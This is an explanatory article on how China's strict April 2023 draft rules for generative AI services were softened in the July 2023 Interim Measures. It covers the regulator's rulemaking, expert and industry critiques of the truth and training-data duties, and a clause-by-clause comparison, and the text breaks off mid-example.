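# China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI: How a Strict Draft Was Softened

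## What the April 2023 draft demanded and where it came from

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, are China's national rules for chatbots, image generators and similar systems offered to the public. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request, and China was among the first countries to write binding rules for it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, published a much stricter version on 11 April 2023, called the Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (Draft for Comment). That draft would have made companies responsible for the truth of their systems' output and of the data used to train them. Seven agencies issued the looser Interim Measures three months later. The episode tests how far a state can control what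 AI systems produce without holding back the industry that builds them.

### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The CAC is both a Communist Party body and a state body. Its forerunner opened in May 2011 as an office for online content and propaganda under the State Council, China's cabinet, according to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. In 2014 the State Council reorganised the office and gave it authority over online content. The office also served a Party group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi Jinping. Since 2018 it has officially been a single institution with two nameplates, under the Party's Central Committee.

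The Cybersecurity Law (2016), the Data Security Law (2021) and the Personal Information Protection Law (2021) have since widened the CAC's reach. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion for violating these laws and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. It also directs TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, as The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) notes.

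Despite this power, the CAC's own rules rank low in the legal order. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) puts laws passed by the legislature above the State Council's administrative regulations, and both above departmental rules, which ministries and bodies like the CAC issue. A departmental rule may only carry out what higher law provides for. It cannot reduce the rights of citizens or companies or add to their duties without a basis in higher law. The State Council can also amend or annul it. The draft therefore named the three statutes as its legal basis in Article 1.

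It was uncertain whether the CAC's texts counted as departmental rules because, as DigiChina pointed out, the statutes mention the CAC separately from "State Council departments". An amendment to the Legislation Law that took effect on 15 March 2023, less than four weeks before the draft appeared, may have eased the problem by allowing other bodies "prescribed by law" to issue departmental rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on that year's legislative session, cites as an example the State Cryptography Administration, another Party body with a state name.

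### Two earlier regulations and the arrival of ChatGPT

The CAC had already regulated algorithms twice. It first regulated the software that decides which news, videos or products a user sees. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows that regulation back to a dispute over Toutiao, a popular news app whose founder said in 2016 that it needed no editor-in-chief. The Party could always find the person who had chosen to promote a story in a newspaper or on a website, but Toutiao left that choice to an algorithm. The resulting rules on recommendation algorithms, signed on 31 December 2021 and in force from March 2022, required platforms to intervene manually in their lists of trending topics. They also let users switch recommendations off and, after a magazine exposé and a public outcry, protected delivery workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm.

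The same rules created algorithm filing. If an algorithm has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that it could sway opinion or organise people, the company must register it with the CAC within ten working days of starting the service. The company files the algorithm's name, type and use, along with its own assessment of the algorithm's security. The CAC publishes a short version of the entry but not the rest, which includes the datasets used for training. By April 2023 it had published four batches of entries, including algorithms from Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to *China's proposals to regulate generative AI*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Chinese authorities keep registries of this kind for everything from construction projects to the colour of cars, in principle to record information rather than to grant permission.

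The second regulation dealt with "deep synthesis", the use of AI to create or alter media. It began as a response to deepfakes, after videos that swapped one actress's face for another's spread online in 2019. Tencent's research institute promoted "deep synthesis" as a milder term, arguing that "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology, and the CAC adopted it. The deep synthesis rules of 25 November 2022 banned fake news, required labels on synthetic content and required providers to review both user inputs and the resulting outputs. Formally, the rules also covered generated text.

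Five days after the signing, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese companies rushed to offer similar products (DigiChina, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*), and the CAC decided that its new rules were already inadequate. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, gives two reasons. A label helps a viewer who might mistake a fake video for a real one, but it does much less about a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The deep synthesis rules also covered only services provided over the internet, so they didn't apply to a system running offline. The CAC tends to issue rules quickly and revise them as problems appear, so writing another regulation to fill the gaps was normal practice.

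The draft went further than was needed to fix the existing rules. Huang and Curl observed in *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations* that earlier CAC rules had concentrated on harmful output that threatened national security, whereas the draft demanded that models be accurate.

### What the draft required

The draft had 21 short articles. Article 2, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, applies the rules to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and to services for the public in mainland China. On that reading, the rules would cover a laboratory with no users. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering only those who develop or use such products in order to serve the public. The draft also left unclear who "the public" was. Lawyers at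 the firm Covington, writing on the blog Inside Privacy (2023), could not tell whether the rules covered services sold only to businesses, or foreign services not aimed at China.

Article 4 set the rules on content. Output had to reflect the Core Socialist Values, the official list of values used in practice to justify political censorship. It could not contain subversion of state power, separatism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography or false information, or anything that "may upset economic order or social order". Providers had to take steps against discrimination and respect intellectual property and privacy. A separate clause required generated content to be "true and accurate". These duties could conflict. A correct answer about a bank's bad loans might well upset economic order, and the draft had no rule for which duty came first.

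Article 5 held anyone offering a generative AI service responsible "as the producer of the content", as if the company had written the answer itself. The article expressly included suppliers of programming interfaces (APIs), which other firms use to build a model into their own products. If a travel agency used another company's model for its help desk, the model's supplier would have been responsible for what the help desk told customers. Making someone legally responsible as the author of machine-written text reflects a logic familiar from the Toutiao affair.

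Article 6 required a provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC and complete algorithm filing before opening a service to the public. The assessment came from a 2018 regulation written for forums, live streaming and similar services. Under that regulation, a company examines, or pays an outside firm to examine, matters such as how it verifies users' identities and reviews content. The recommendation rules had allowed companies to file after launch and had required filing only for services able to sway opinion or organise people. Article 6 had no such threshold for either step, so a poetry generator faced the same procedure as a general chatbot.

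Article 7's demands on training data were at least as heavy. They covered pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and the later "optimisation" training that refines its behaviour. Providers were responsible for the legality of every source. The data could not infringe intellectual property, and could include personal information only with the person's consent or on another legal ground. Providers also had to be able to ensure the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Where people labelled data by hand, Article 8 required clear instructions, training for the labellers and spot checks of their work.

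Article 9 required users to give their real identities. Article 11 barred providers from building profiles from users' questions and habits, passing their input to others, or unlawfully keeping input that revealed who they were. An exception for cases where "laws or regulations provide otherwise" left room for access by the authorities. Sheehan finds the same pattern across China's algorithm rules, which protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state.

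If a provider found banned output or a user reported it, Article 15 required the provider, in addition to filtering, to retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to keep the system from generating such content again. Article 17 required providers to supply, as the CAC and other authorities required, information that could affect users' trust, including the source, scale and quality of training data and a description of the underlying algorithms. Inside Privacy noted that the article did not specify who should receive this information. This matters considerably to a company, because publication, unlike a confidential report to a regulator, would reveal the information to competitors.

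Article 20 left most punishment to the three statutes. Where those set no penalty, the authorities could warn a provider and order corrections. If the provider refused, or the case was serious, they were to suspend or terminate the service and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly US$1,500 to US$15,000 at the time. For a large company, losing the service would have been a far more serious penalty than the fine.

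### Why no provider could guarantee the truth

Most of these duties were burdensome but possible. The duty of truth was different, because of how language models work.

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it copied from the web. The collection includes mistakes, rumours, satire, old statistics and pages that contradict one another. It is too large for any staff to check sentence by sentence, and even a checked collection would go out of date. A true statement about who runs a ministry, for example, becomes false when someone new is appointed. Sheehan called Article 7's standard "potentially impossible" for models trained on material from millions of websites.

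Perfect data would not solve the problem either. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model scores likely continuations of a text higher than unlikely ones. The model then uses those scores to compose each answer fragment by fragment, rather than looking up stored facts. The likely answer is nearly always true when thousands of pages repeat the fact, but for an obscure fact the model may have learned little beyond the usual form of such an answer, and it can produce something plausible but wrong. Engineers call this hallucination, and Sheehan described it in 2023 as an unsolved technical problem.

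Suppose a student asks a chatbot when the footbridge in a small county town opened. The provider has licensed its data, filtered out known falsehoods and tested the system before launch. The bridge opened in 1994, but the training data mention it only once, without a date, and contain many sentences about bridges from the 1980s. The chatbot answers 1987. Despite the provider's precautions, the answer breaches Article 4, which made no allowance for reasonable care. Under Article 15, the provider would then have three months to prevent a repetition. Training the model on the correct date would fix this error but not similar errors about other obscure bridges. Connecting the model to a search engine, or training it to decline questions it is likely to get wrong, reduces the number of such errors. But the draft set no acceptable number, so read literally, it required providers to eliminate them.

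### How the CAC makes a rule

A published draft in China is both a warning and an invitation to bargain, and the drafting process explains why this one could still change so much. Work starts in one of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus. The Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law seems to have written the two earlier regulations, but Sheehan infers that the generative AI draft came from the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, because that office was named to receive comments. The CAC knows more about content control than about the technology, so it relies on outside experts. A single regulation may involve more than a hundred of them, from universities, think tanks and companies, and some draft passages themselves.

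The text then circulates among the CAC's other bureaus and the ministries it affects, in that order, before the public sees it. The State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), which revised the regulation on how departments make rules, sets a normal minimum of 30 days for public comment. The CAC kept to this minimum by accepting comments on the generative AI draft until 10 May 2023. Officials revise the text in response to the comments and circulate it among the ministries again before the final version appears.

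By then other agencies have usually joined the CAC. It issued the drafts of both earlier regulations alone, but the industry and public security ministries co-signed the final versions. The reasons are both legal and political. Under the State Council's regulation, departments must make a rule jointly when its subject falls within the powers of several of them, and a rule that one of them issues alone is invalid. Co-signatures also bring other agencies' enforcement powers, and those agencies may want something in return. When the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms, the final text included a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices that was not in the CAC's draft. Sheehan thinks the competition authority most likely asked for it.

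## The argument over the draft, in China and abroad

The CAC took comments on the draft for a month, and the public argument continued until the final text appeared in July 2023. Most participants accepted that China should regulate generative AI. They disagreed about how much the state could require providers to guarantee and which services it needed to check.

### The case for acting early

In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng (2023) read the draft as showing that the CAC worried mainly about people using the technology to spread false or sensitive information and so sway opinion or organise crowds. The CAC also had recent scandals in mind, including data leaks, fraud and foreign cases that the Chinese press had covered widely, such as suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

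Two researchers argued publicly for regulation in *Experts' take on AI service management* (2023), a set of three short essays in the state-owned English-language newspaper China Daily. Liu Feng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences cited a Europol warning that criminals could use ChatGPT for phishing and to imitate how a particular person speaks. Fabricated news and video could even set off political unrest. Liu wanted the law to settle what the technology may be used for, who is responsible for it and how courts should handle the disputes it causes.

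Chen Zhi, of the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, disputed the argument that rules should wait until the risks are better known. Chen conceded that governments usually start with informal guidance, and that American regulators had left the early internet largely alone. But Chen argued that large models were spreading too fast for governments or the public to prepare, and that their risks were unusually hard to forecast because nobody could predict what the training data contained, what users would ask or what the system would answer.

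Unpredictable output is a reason to regulate, but it is also one reason providers can't promise accuracy. Chen partly admitted this, reporting doubts about whether providers could obtain consent from everyone whose personal information was in their training data, and calling for rules that officials would keep adjusting.

Privacy was another argument for moving quickly. Italy's data protection authority had just banned ChatGPT, and Canadian regulators were investigating it. Caroline Meinhardt, a contributor to DigiChina's April expert forum on the draft, thought Chinese officials might be trying to prevent similar violations by China's own chatbots.

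A mistaken rule also does less damage if it is easy to change. On The China Project's podcast *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translated the draft, said that Chinese regulators get ahead of problems because they are willing to walk rules back. Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, compared the regulators to start-ups that release an unfinished product and then fix it. This approach suits regulators better than it suits a company deciding whether to spend a year's budget on training a model.

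### Data that nobody could certify

Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime were among the companies that gave feedback on the draft, according to Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. Some of the criticism was public, including at a conference on regulating generative AI that Renmin University in Beijing held about two weeks after the draft appeared. Fujio Kawashima of Kobe University reports in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025) that Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of Baidu, argued there that the duty of truth conflicted with the way the technology works. Wu proposed that regulators should at first pursue people who use AI illegally and stop pursuing accuracy.

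The other speaker, Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, thought a blanket demand for true data and true output conflicted with the nature of the technology. The academy belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so companies with money at stake were not the only critics.

Wu's proposal would apply to a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write phishing letters, but it would not help a patient who follows bad medical advice that nobody intended the chatbot to give. The CAC had a fair point that regulation should address this kind of harm too, even if requiring a guarantee of truth was the wrong way to do it.

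Article 7's demands on training data drew the most detailed objections. *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Duan, Cai and Zou, 2023), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, noted that developers take most of their data from the open web, which inevitably includes copyrighted works. Some people argued that excluding those works would make the data worse and less diverse, even though Article 7 required diversity. Daum found the copyright clause circular because it banned data that infringed intellectual property without settling whether training on a copyrighted work counts as infringement, a question that was still open everywhere.

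Chinese copyright law made the problem harder. Xiao (2023), in *Generative AI Services in China*, compared it with European law, which lets companies run automated analysis on works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right. China's Copyright Law has a limited list of exceptions that doesn't include this kind of analysis. A careful provider would therefore need a licence in advance for everything it used. Xiao doubted that China's state-controlled system for licensing works in bulk could handle the demand.

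The accuracy clause was unclear even where the facts were not in dispute. Daum gave the example of an old picture of a unicorn. Unicorns don't exist, but a photograph of the picture is an accurate copy of a real artwork, so it is unclear whether the photograph counts as accurate data. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, asked a similar question about whether output counts as true if it leaves something out, which can mislead as badly as a false statement.

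The draft also posed a problem for smaller companies. Many of them build on open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt, rather than train their own. Sun and Zeng pointed out that the developers of these models often don't disclose all their training data, and that several contributors may have modified a model in turn. If a small firm built a homework helper on such a model, Article 17 could require it to describe training data it had never seen. If the helper produced a banned answer, Article 15 would give the firm three months to stop it happening again, though the cause might lie in the original training or in another contributor's changes. According to Duan and colleagues, even a company with its own model would struggle, because it is hard to trace the source of a bad output and to retrain the model so that it doesn't recur.

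In reply to these complaints, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the draft could conceivably push Chinese teams to build better data filters than their foreign rivals, though she considered a shortage of data more likely. Kaiser Kuo, the podcast's host, asked why Chinese companies couldn't improve their models through training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the higher-rated ones. This training had made ChatGPT much better behaved within months. Schaefer answered that it depended on whether regulators would let companies make mistakes in public while they sorted the problems out. A company liable for every false answer from the first day would not have the freedom OpenAI had to improve ChatGPT while millions of people were using it.

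O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*, read Article 15's three-month period as a sign that enforcement might be flexible. The Han Kun lawyers saw it as a deadline that engineers might not be able to meet. Both readings fit the text, so a company planning a launch could hardly rely on flexible enforcement.

### Who answers for what a chatbot writes

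Article 5 of the draft held even API suppliers liable as producers of the output. Toner observed that European policymakers had been struggling for months over who along the supply chain should be liable, and that the CAC had settled the question in one sentence. She found the answer appealingly simple but expected trouble in practice, because the original developer would be liable even for problems that a client caused by designing its app badly. Toner disclosed in her comment that she sat on the board of OpenAI, which sells API access.

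Providers can shift some of this risk by contract, requiring the developer who supplied a model to compensate them for penalties caused by its failures. Sun and Zeng thought the draft encouraged such contracts, but that their fairness would depend on each side's resources and knowledge of the model. A small app maker buying from Baidu would have less of both. The EU was planning template contract clauses to address this, and the CAC had not said whether it would do anything similar.

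Kang Tianxiong, who teaches at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, attacked Article 5 more directly in China Daily. Kang argued that a developer collects and reads data during training but doesn't create any, so it should not have to guarantee that everything the model later generates is legal. If the service only passes on existing material, Kang wrote, it resembles an internet platform and should get the same "safe harbour", which frees platforms from checking everything their users post. If the answer is new, the user has helped to write it, and Kang objected that the draft largely ignored the user. Kang suggested limiting civil liability to the commercial use of copyrighted works.

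Kang's comparison with platforms is the weak part of the argument. Safe harbour makes sense for platforms because someone else wrote the post and can be held to account for it. When a user asks an innocent question about a neighbour and the chatbot invents a crime, there is no other author to hold to account. Kang is more persuasive about users who set out to get something harmful. Duan and colleagues also questioned whether it is fair to blame the provider every time a user finds a way to produce illegal content. Article 19 of the draft dealt with such users only by requiring providers to cut off their service, which added to providers' duties.

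### Which services needed a check

Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars made a narrower proposal, which would keep the security assessment but remove the provision in Article 6 that applied it to every generative AI service. Only services that actually had public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity would have to undergo it.

The proposal would have brought back a threshold already in Chinese law. A tool that removes the background from product photographs could have gone straight to market, and the CAC could have spent its time on chatbots with millions of users. That mattered because it was unclear how many models the CAC could examine. Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told DigiChina that the work combined content regulation with technical knowledge, and that officials used to policing content might not be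 able to do it.

The scholars' amendment would have required someone to decide in advance which services could sway opinion. A general chatbot can write a political slogan as easily as a recipe if a user asks for one, so it would almost certainly have counted as such a service. The amendment would therefore have greatly helped makers of narrow tools but hardly helped the companies competing with ChatGPT.

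Sun and Zeng raised two more cases in which it was unclear whether users counted as "the public": a model licensed to one company for its own staff, and an open-source model that anyone could download. The two earlier regulations had applied regardless of who the customer was. Sun and Zeng concluded from the new wording that the CAC now cared more about protecting society as a whole than about individual interests such as privacy. If so, it had little reason to regulate a tool used only inside a company.

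### Would the draft hold Chinese AI back?

Foreign specialists mostly expected the draft to hurt Chinese developers if it took effect unchanged. Toner argued that data was already a bottleneck for the most advanced models, and that Article 7 would leave Chinese groups struggling to assemble the huge datasets they needed to keep up. Kimball Chen expected companies to spend more than their Western competitors on moderating data and output, and perhaps to delay commercial products. Schaefer said Chinese companies could not legally compete on these terms. She predicted that they would tell the CAC so and that a negotiation would follow.

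Rogier Creemers of Leiden University was less alarmed. Since 2014, the CAC had issued very similar rules for every kind of online content, with the same lists of banned material and the same liability for large providers. He expected regulation to push Chinese AI in a different direction. Baidu had already announced partnerships with makers of cars and household goods for its chatbot Ernie, and people don't usually ask such products for political opinions. Government plans also favoured services for disabled people and poor rural areas short of doctors and teachers. Zac Haluza, an editor at DigiChina, similarly thought developers might aim for regulatory "safe zones" such as office and industrial software.

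Schaefer gave the example of a carmaker that owns its customer data, has anonymised it according to the rules and wants to use it for one purpose, which a regulator can check. Kuo objected that nobody needs an enormous neural network for a job like that. A car assistant that understands ordinary speech generally depends on a language model trained on a very wide range of text, so Article 7 would still affect the carmaker's supplier even if the assistant never discussed politics. Creemers's argument about where the content rules would steer companies doesn't remove the obstacle that Toner saw in the data rules.

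Triolo focused on censorship. For more than two decades China had blocked websites and searched for forbidden words. That approach fails with a chatbot, which can discuss a banned subject without using any word on the list. Companies would have to build political limits into the model itself, which he called political alignment. Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations said they could do this by training the model on material that China's censorship had already filtered, or by using human feedback to steer it away from certain answers. Both methods require money and staff. Triolo added that a model with too many guardrails gives predictable and therefore uninteresting answers. He expected the rules to serve at first mainly as a deterrent, which would force the more than 20 Chinese developers to work out their own methods.

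American export controls might also slow these companies down, since they had restricted access to the most advanced chips. Schaefer said that some companies were renting computing power from cloud providers instead, which would help only temporarily. If Chinese models did fall behind, it would be hard to tell how much of the gap was due to the CAC.

### What other governments could learn

In the DigiChina forum, Sheehan compared two ways of writing AI law. China's is "vertical", with a separate regulation for each application, while the EU's AI Act is "horizontal" and covers most uses at once. A vertical rule can be precise, but a new application may require a new rule. The CAC was drafting this one three months after the last had taken effect. It could work so fast because it reused tools such as algorithm filing. A Carnegie Endowment (2023) paper likened the algorithm registry to scaffolding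 that would also help China build a national AI law.

Other countries could copy a registry fairly easily, but they would find it harder to match the speed of China's rulemaking, which comes partly from one-party rule. As Schaefer pointed out, Chinese officials can revise a regulation without having to argue with an opposition each time.

The United States had little comparable to the draft. Daum said the American approach gave companies a very long leash, and cited Twitter as an example of the risk, since it had decent standards until new management changed them. Schaefer called the comparison with China "embarrassing" because the United States still had no effective federal law on consumer privacy.

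Many Americans argued that AI mattered so much to economic and military power that restraining it would be a strategic blunder. O'Shaughnessy replied that the Chinese government evidently disagreed, since it had proposed rules that, taken literally, would all but prohibit the technology. He also argued that systems that spread discrimination and misinformation would damage public trust and so weaken a democracy in the longer run. His second argument is stronger than his first. The draft was still open to negotiation, so it is weak evidence of how much economic growth China's leaders were prepared to give up, and their willingness to regulate would not show that regulation had a low economic cost.

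O'Shaughnessy didn't want democracies to copy the text either. Its provisions on privacy, transparency and discrimination resembled principles that Western governments had endorsed. But the text was short, at about 2,300 Chinese characters, and left officials to decide what most of its terms meant. It also placed no limits on the government's own use of AI. He concluded that such principles protect people only where independent institutions can watch how regulators apply them.

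### The silence on political control

None of these Chinese critics asked the CAC to drop the Core Socialist Values or the ban on content that subverts state power. The Han Kun lawyers noted the draft's emphasis on "ideological security", then turned to accuracy, liability and retraining. Wu's plan to pursue illegal uses would have left every political prohibition in force. Xiao, who was at a Hungarian university, mentioned users' freedom of expression, but only because providers might remove lawful content on copyright grounds.

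Limits on public debate explain part of this. According to Daum, the Chinese authorities mainly punish speech that leads to a disturbance, but people can't tell beforehand what will count as one, so they also hold back harmless remarks. Since 2013 the offence of "picking quarrels" has applied to conduct online. An executive who publicly challenged the political clause would also have been challenging the agency that assessed the company's products.

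Money also partly explains why critics focused on the duties on truth and training data rather than the political bans. Those duties were largely new, while the bans were familiar from the earlier content rules that Creemers described. A company trying to limit its costs would have attacked the new duties first, even in a country with free debate. The Han Kun lawyers advised their clients to "assuage regulators' security concerns" and so win more room for the industry, which is hard to do while disputing those concerns. Some critics may also have agreed with the bans, though we can't tell how many from their public comments.

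The draft's requirement that generated content be truthful was partly political. Schaefer asked who would decide what counted as accurate or objective, and Kuo replied that the Party would. At the Renmin University conference, Wu and Cheng based their objections to the requirement on how language models work, an argument that even an engineer from a ministry's own research institute could make in public.

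## What the July text changed, what it kept, and why

The CAC and six other agencies published the Interim Measures on 13 July 2023. They had 24 articles, up from 21 in the draft. Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun compared the two Chinese versions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023) and marked every provision as adjusted, added, merged or partly deleted. The table gives the main differences, based on the Chinese wording.

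| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products and serving the mainland public (Art. 2, disputed wording) | Services to the mainland public; explicit exemption for organisations that offer the public no such service (Art. 2) |
| Political content | Output must reflect the Core Socialist Values (Art. 4) | Providers and users must uphold the Core Socialist Values (Art. 4) |
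| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Lawful sources; provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Lawful sources for data and base models; effective measures to improve the same qualities (Art. 7) |
| Responsibility for output | Provider, including API supplier, is producer of the content (Art. 5) | Provider, including API supplier, is producer of "online information content" (Arts. 9, 22) |
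| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All public services, before launch (Art. 6) | Services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity; no stated timing (Art. 17) |
| Banned output | Filtering, then retraining or similar steps within three months (Art. 15) | Prompt removal, retraining or similar steps, and a report to the authorities; no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Real identities | Provider must require them (Art. 9) | No clause |
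| Profiling of users | Banned (Art. 11) | No clause, but a ban on collecting unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
| Information about the model | Provider supplies what could affect users' trust (Art. 17) | Provider explains data and algorithms to inspectors and gives technical help (Art. 19) |
| Labelling | Under the deep synthesis rules (Art. 16) | The same (Art. 12) |
| Penalties where statutes set none | Warning, suspension or termination, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warning or suspension (Art. 21) |
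| Foreign services | No separate article | CAC can have other bodies block them (Art. 20) |
| Support for industry | One short article (Art. 3) | Promises on regulation, data and computing power (Arts. 3, 5, 6) |

### From guaranteed truth to effective measures

According to Sun and Zeng, the Interim Measures hold providers responsible for their conduct rather than for results, as the draft had done. Under the draft, a chatbot that gave the wrong opening date for a footbridge would have breached the rules even if its provider had tried to prevent such errors. The final text requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy.

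The final text also narrowed the draft's ban on "false information" to "false and harmful information", which it lists among the kinds of content that laws and administrative regulations already forbid. A wrong date for a footbridge, for example, is false but harmless. Kawashima concludes that the Interim Measures tolerate a certain amount of hallucination. However, nobody defined what makes a provider's measures "effective", so an official could still cite a bad answer as evidence that they had failed.

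Retraining stayed in the text, although Sun and Zeng describe the new Article 14 as requiring providers only to stop, remove and report illegal content. Under the Chinese text, providers must still correct the problem through "model optimisation training" or other measures. The July version dropped the deadline, which would have forced companies to retrain outside their normal development cycles and keep updating old models, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. The requirement also became narrower: Article 15 of the draft covered any output that fell short of the rules, including an innocent mistake, whereas Article 14 covers only illegal content. However, providers must now report such content to the authorities.

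Article 14 doesn't exempt a provider that removes illegal content from liability for having produced it, and Article 9 still treats the provider as the producer. Article 14 therefore falls short of the safe harbour that Kang Tianxiong had wanted for developers, although Li Aijun likened it to one in a comment for the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

The agencies removed the sentence making providers responsible for the legality of their training data sources, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reported. Article 7 still requires lawful sources, however, and now requires them for base models as well as data. A small company that adapts an open-source model therefore has to ask where the model came from. The copyright clause changed from a ban on data containing infringing content to a ban on infringing other people's rights, which leaves open whether training on a copyrighted book is an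 infringement.

The new disclosure rule was a clearer gain for companies. The draft had left them unsure whether they would have to publish details of their training data and algorithms. Under Article 19, this information goes to inspectors, who must keep commercial secrets confidential. Sun and Zeng still consider the article stricter in one respect, because they think it requires the actual data and algorithms rather than descriptions. Kawashima reads it as a relaxation. The Chinese text requires explanations plus "necessary" technical and data support, so inspectors could probably demand access to a dataset, but a company doesn't have to hand everything over at each inspection.

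### What other laws still require

Some of the deletions matter less than they seem to. The draft's real-name clause only told providers to collect identities "in accordance with" the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force after the clause was dropped. Kawashima therefore sees no great change, whereas Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, inferred from the deletion that people could now use chatbots anonymously. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, were less certain. They suggested that the CAC might have dropped the clause because chatbots mainly converse with users rather than publish, and because an API supplier may have no way to check who the final user is. They still warned clients that other rules might require real names.

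Removing the draft's fine was an even smaller concession. Article 21 still refers most violations to the statutes, under which the CAC had already fined DiDi far more than the draft's maximum. It matters more that the authorities lost the power to terminate a service, though they can still suspend one, and Article 21 sets no limit on how long.

Ending the profiling ban gave companies more real freedom. The Personal Information Protection Law still applies, but it allows many uses of personal data with the person's consent, while the draft had banned profiling unless another law provided otherwise. Duan and colleagues expected providers to have more room to improve their models with what users type. Some of that freedom came from reducing users' protection. The agencies also narrowed the duty to prevent excessive reliance on AI from all users to minors.

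The rules against discrimination changed in ways English readers could easily miss. The Chinese list of forbidden grounds added health and dropped race (种族) but kept ethnicity. The translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) still includes race. The draft's Article 4 already had eight grounds, although Jia and Wang counted the long list as a new burden on companies. The agencies also deleted a separate article that prohibited discriminatory output based on a user's race, nationality or sex.

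### Political control and the new duties

The July text did not soften the political rules. The agencies dropped the draft's vague ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", but they added bans on content that harms the nation's image, endangers its interests or undermines social stability. Kawashima thinks the list of banned content became more predictable because it now refers to content that existing laws forbid. That helps only a little, since a correct answer about a bank's bad loans could still be said to threaten social stability.

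Providers also remained responsible for output. The July text calls them "producers of online information content", a term from a 2019 CAC regulation on websites and social media, whereas the draft had used an undefined term. Sun and Zeng find the new term only slightly clearer. The 2019 regulation was written for people who write, copy or publish material themselves, but a chatbot's provider doesn't know what its users will ask.

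The July text shifts some of the burden to users. Article 4 applies to the "provision and use" of generative AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for separatist slogans may be breaking the rules along with the company. Article 21 sets penalties only for providers, though users can be punished under public security or criminal law. Providers must sign a service agreement with registered users, which lets them allocate some risk by contract but not escape their duties to the state. If a user does something illegal, the provider can now start by warning the user or limiting functions, whereas the draft required suspension or termination. The provider must also keep records and report the user to the authorities, which the draft did not require.

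Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC notifies other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking. OpenAI didn't accept registrations from China, but people had bought ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao, as Sun and Zeng note. Months before this article existed, the authorities had reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group to stop offering access to ChatGPT on their platforms. According to Duan and colleagues, a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own public product must comply with the Interim Measures itself.

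Articles 3, 5 and 6 encourage the industry by calling for "tolerant and cautious" regulation graded by type of service, more public data for training and better sharing of computing power. Data and computing power were both scarce, because the internet holds relatively little Chinese-language data and American export controls had limited the supply of advanced chips. But the articles only "encourage" and "promote", so a company that can't get chips has no claim against anyone under Article 6.

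### Whether the draft ever covered research

How large a concession the research exemption was depends on what the draft covered, though most summaries treat it as one of the largest. Sheehan reads the draft as applying to research and development as well as to public services, in line with the translation by Huang and colleagues. Sun and Zeng called that translation misleading in June 2023, before the final text appeared. They read the draft as covering only people who developed or used generative AI and also offered it to the public, which would mean that it never applied to a laboratory with no users.

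Sun and Zeng's reading is more convincing. The Chinese sentence puts development, use and service to the public in a single condition, and the rest of the draft supports their reading. Nearly all the draft's duties, including those on training data, fell on "providers", whom Article 5 defined as those offering services. Even if Article 2 had covered a laboratory with no users, the draft would have imposed very few duties on it.

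The exemption was still useful to companies whose staff used AI for tasks such as writing reports. They could not tell from the draft whether their employees were "the public", and the final text largely settles that. Sun and Zeng add that the CAC's public WeChat account carried an expert opinion supporting internal use and the supply of generative AI from one such organisation to another. Duan and colleagues also expected a much lighter burden during model development. That is true for models that never reach the public, but Article 7 still governs the training of models that do.

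### One model in public and in private

Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances adapts an open-source model and uses it in two ways. On the company's website, the model runs a chatbot that will discuss anything from recipes to the news. The company's engineers also use the model to summarise repair reports, through a tool that only they can access.

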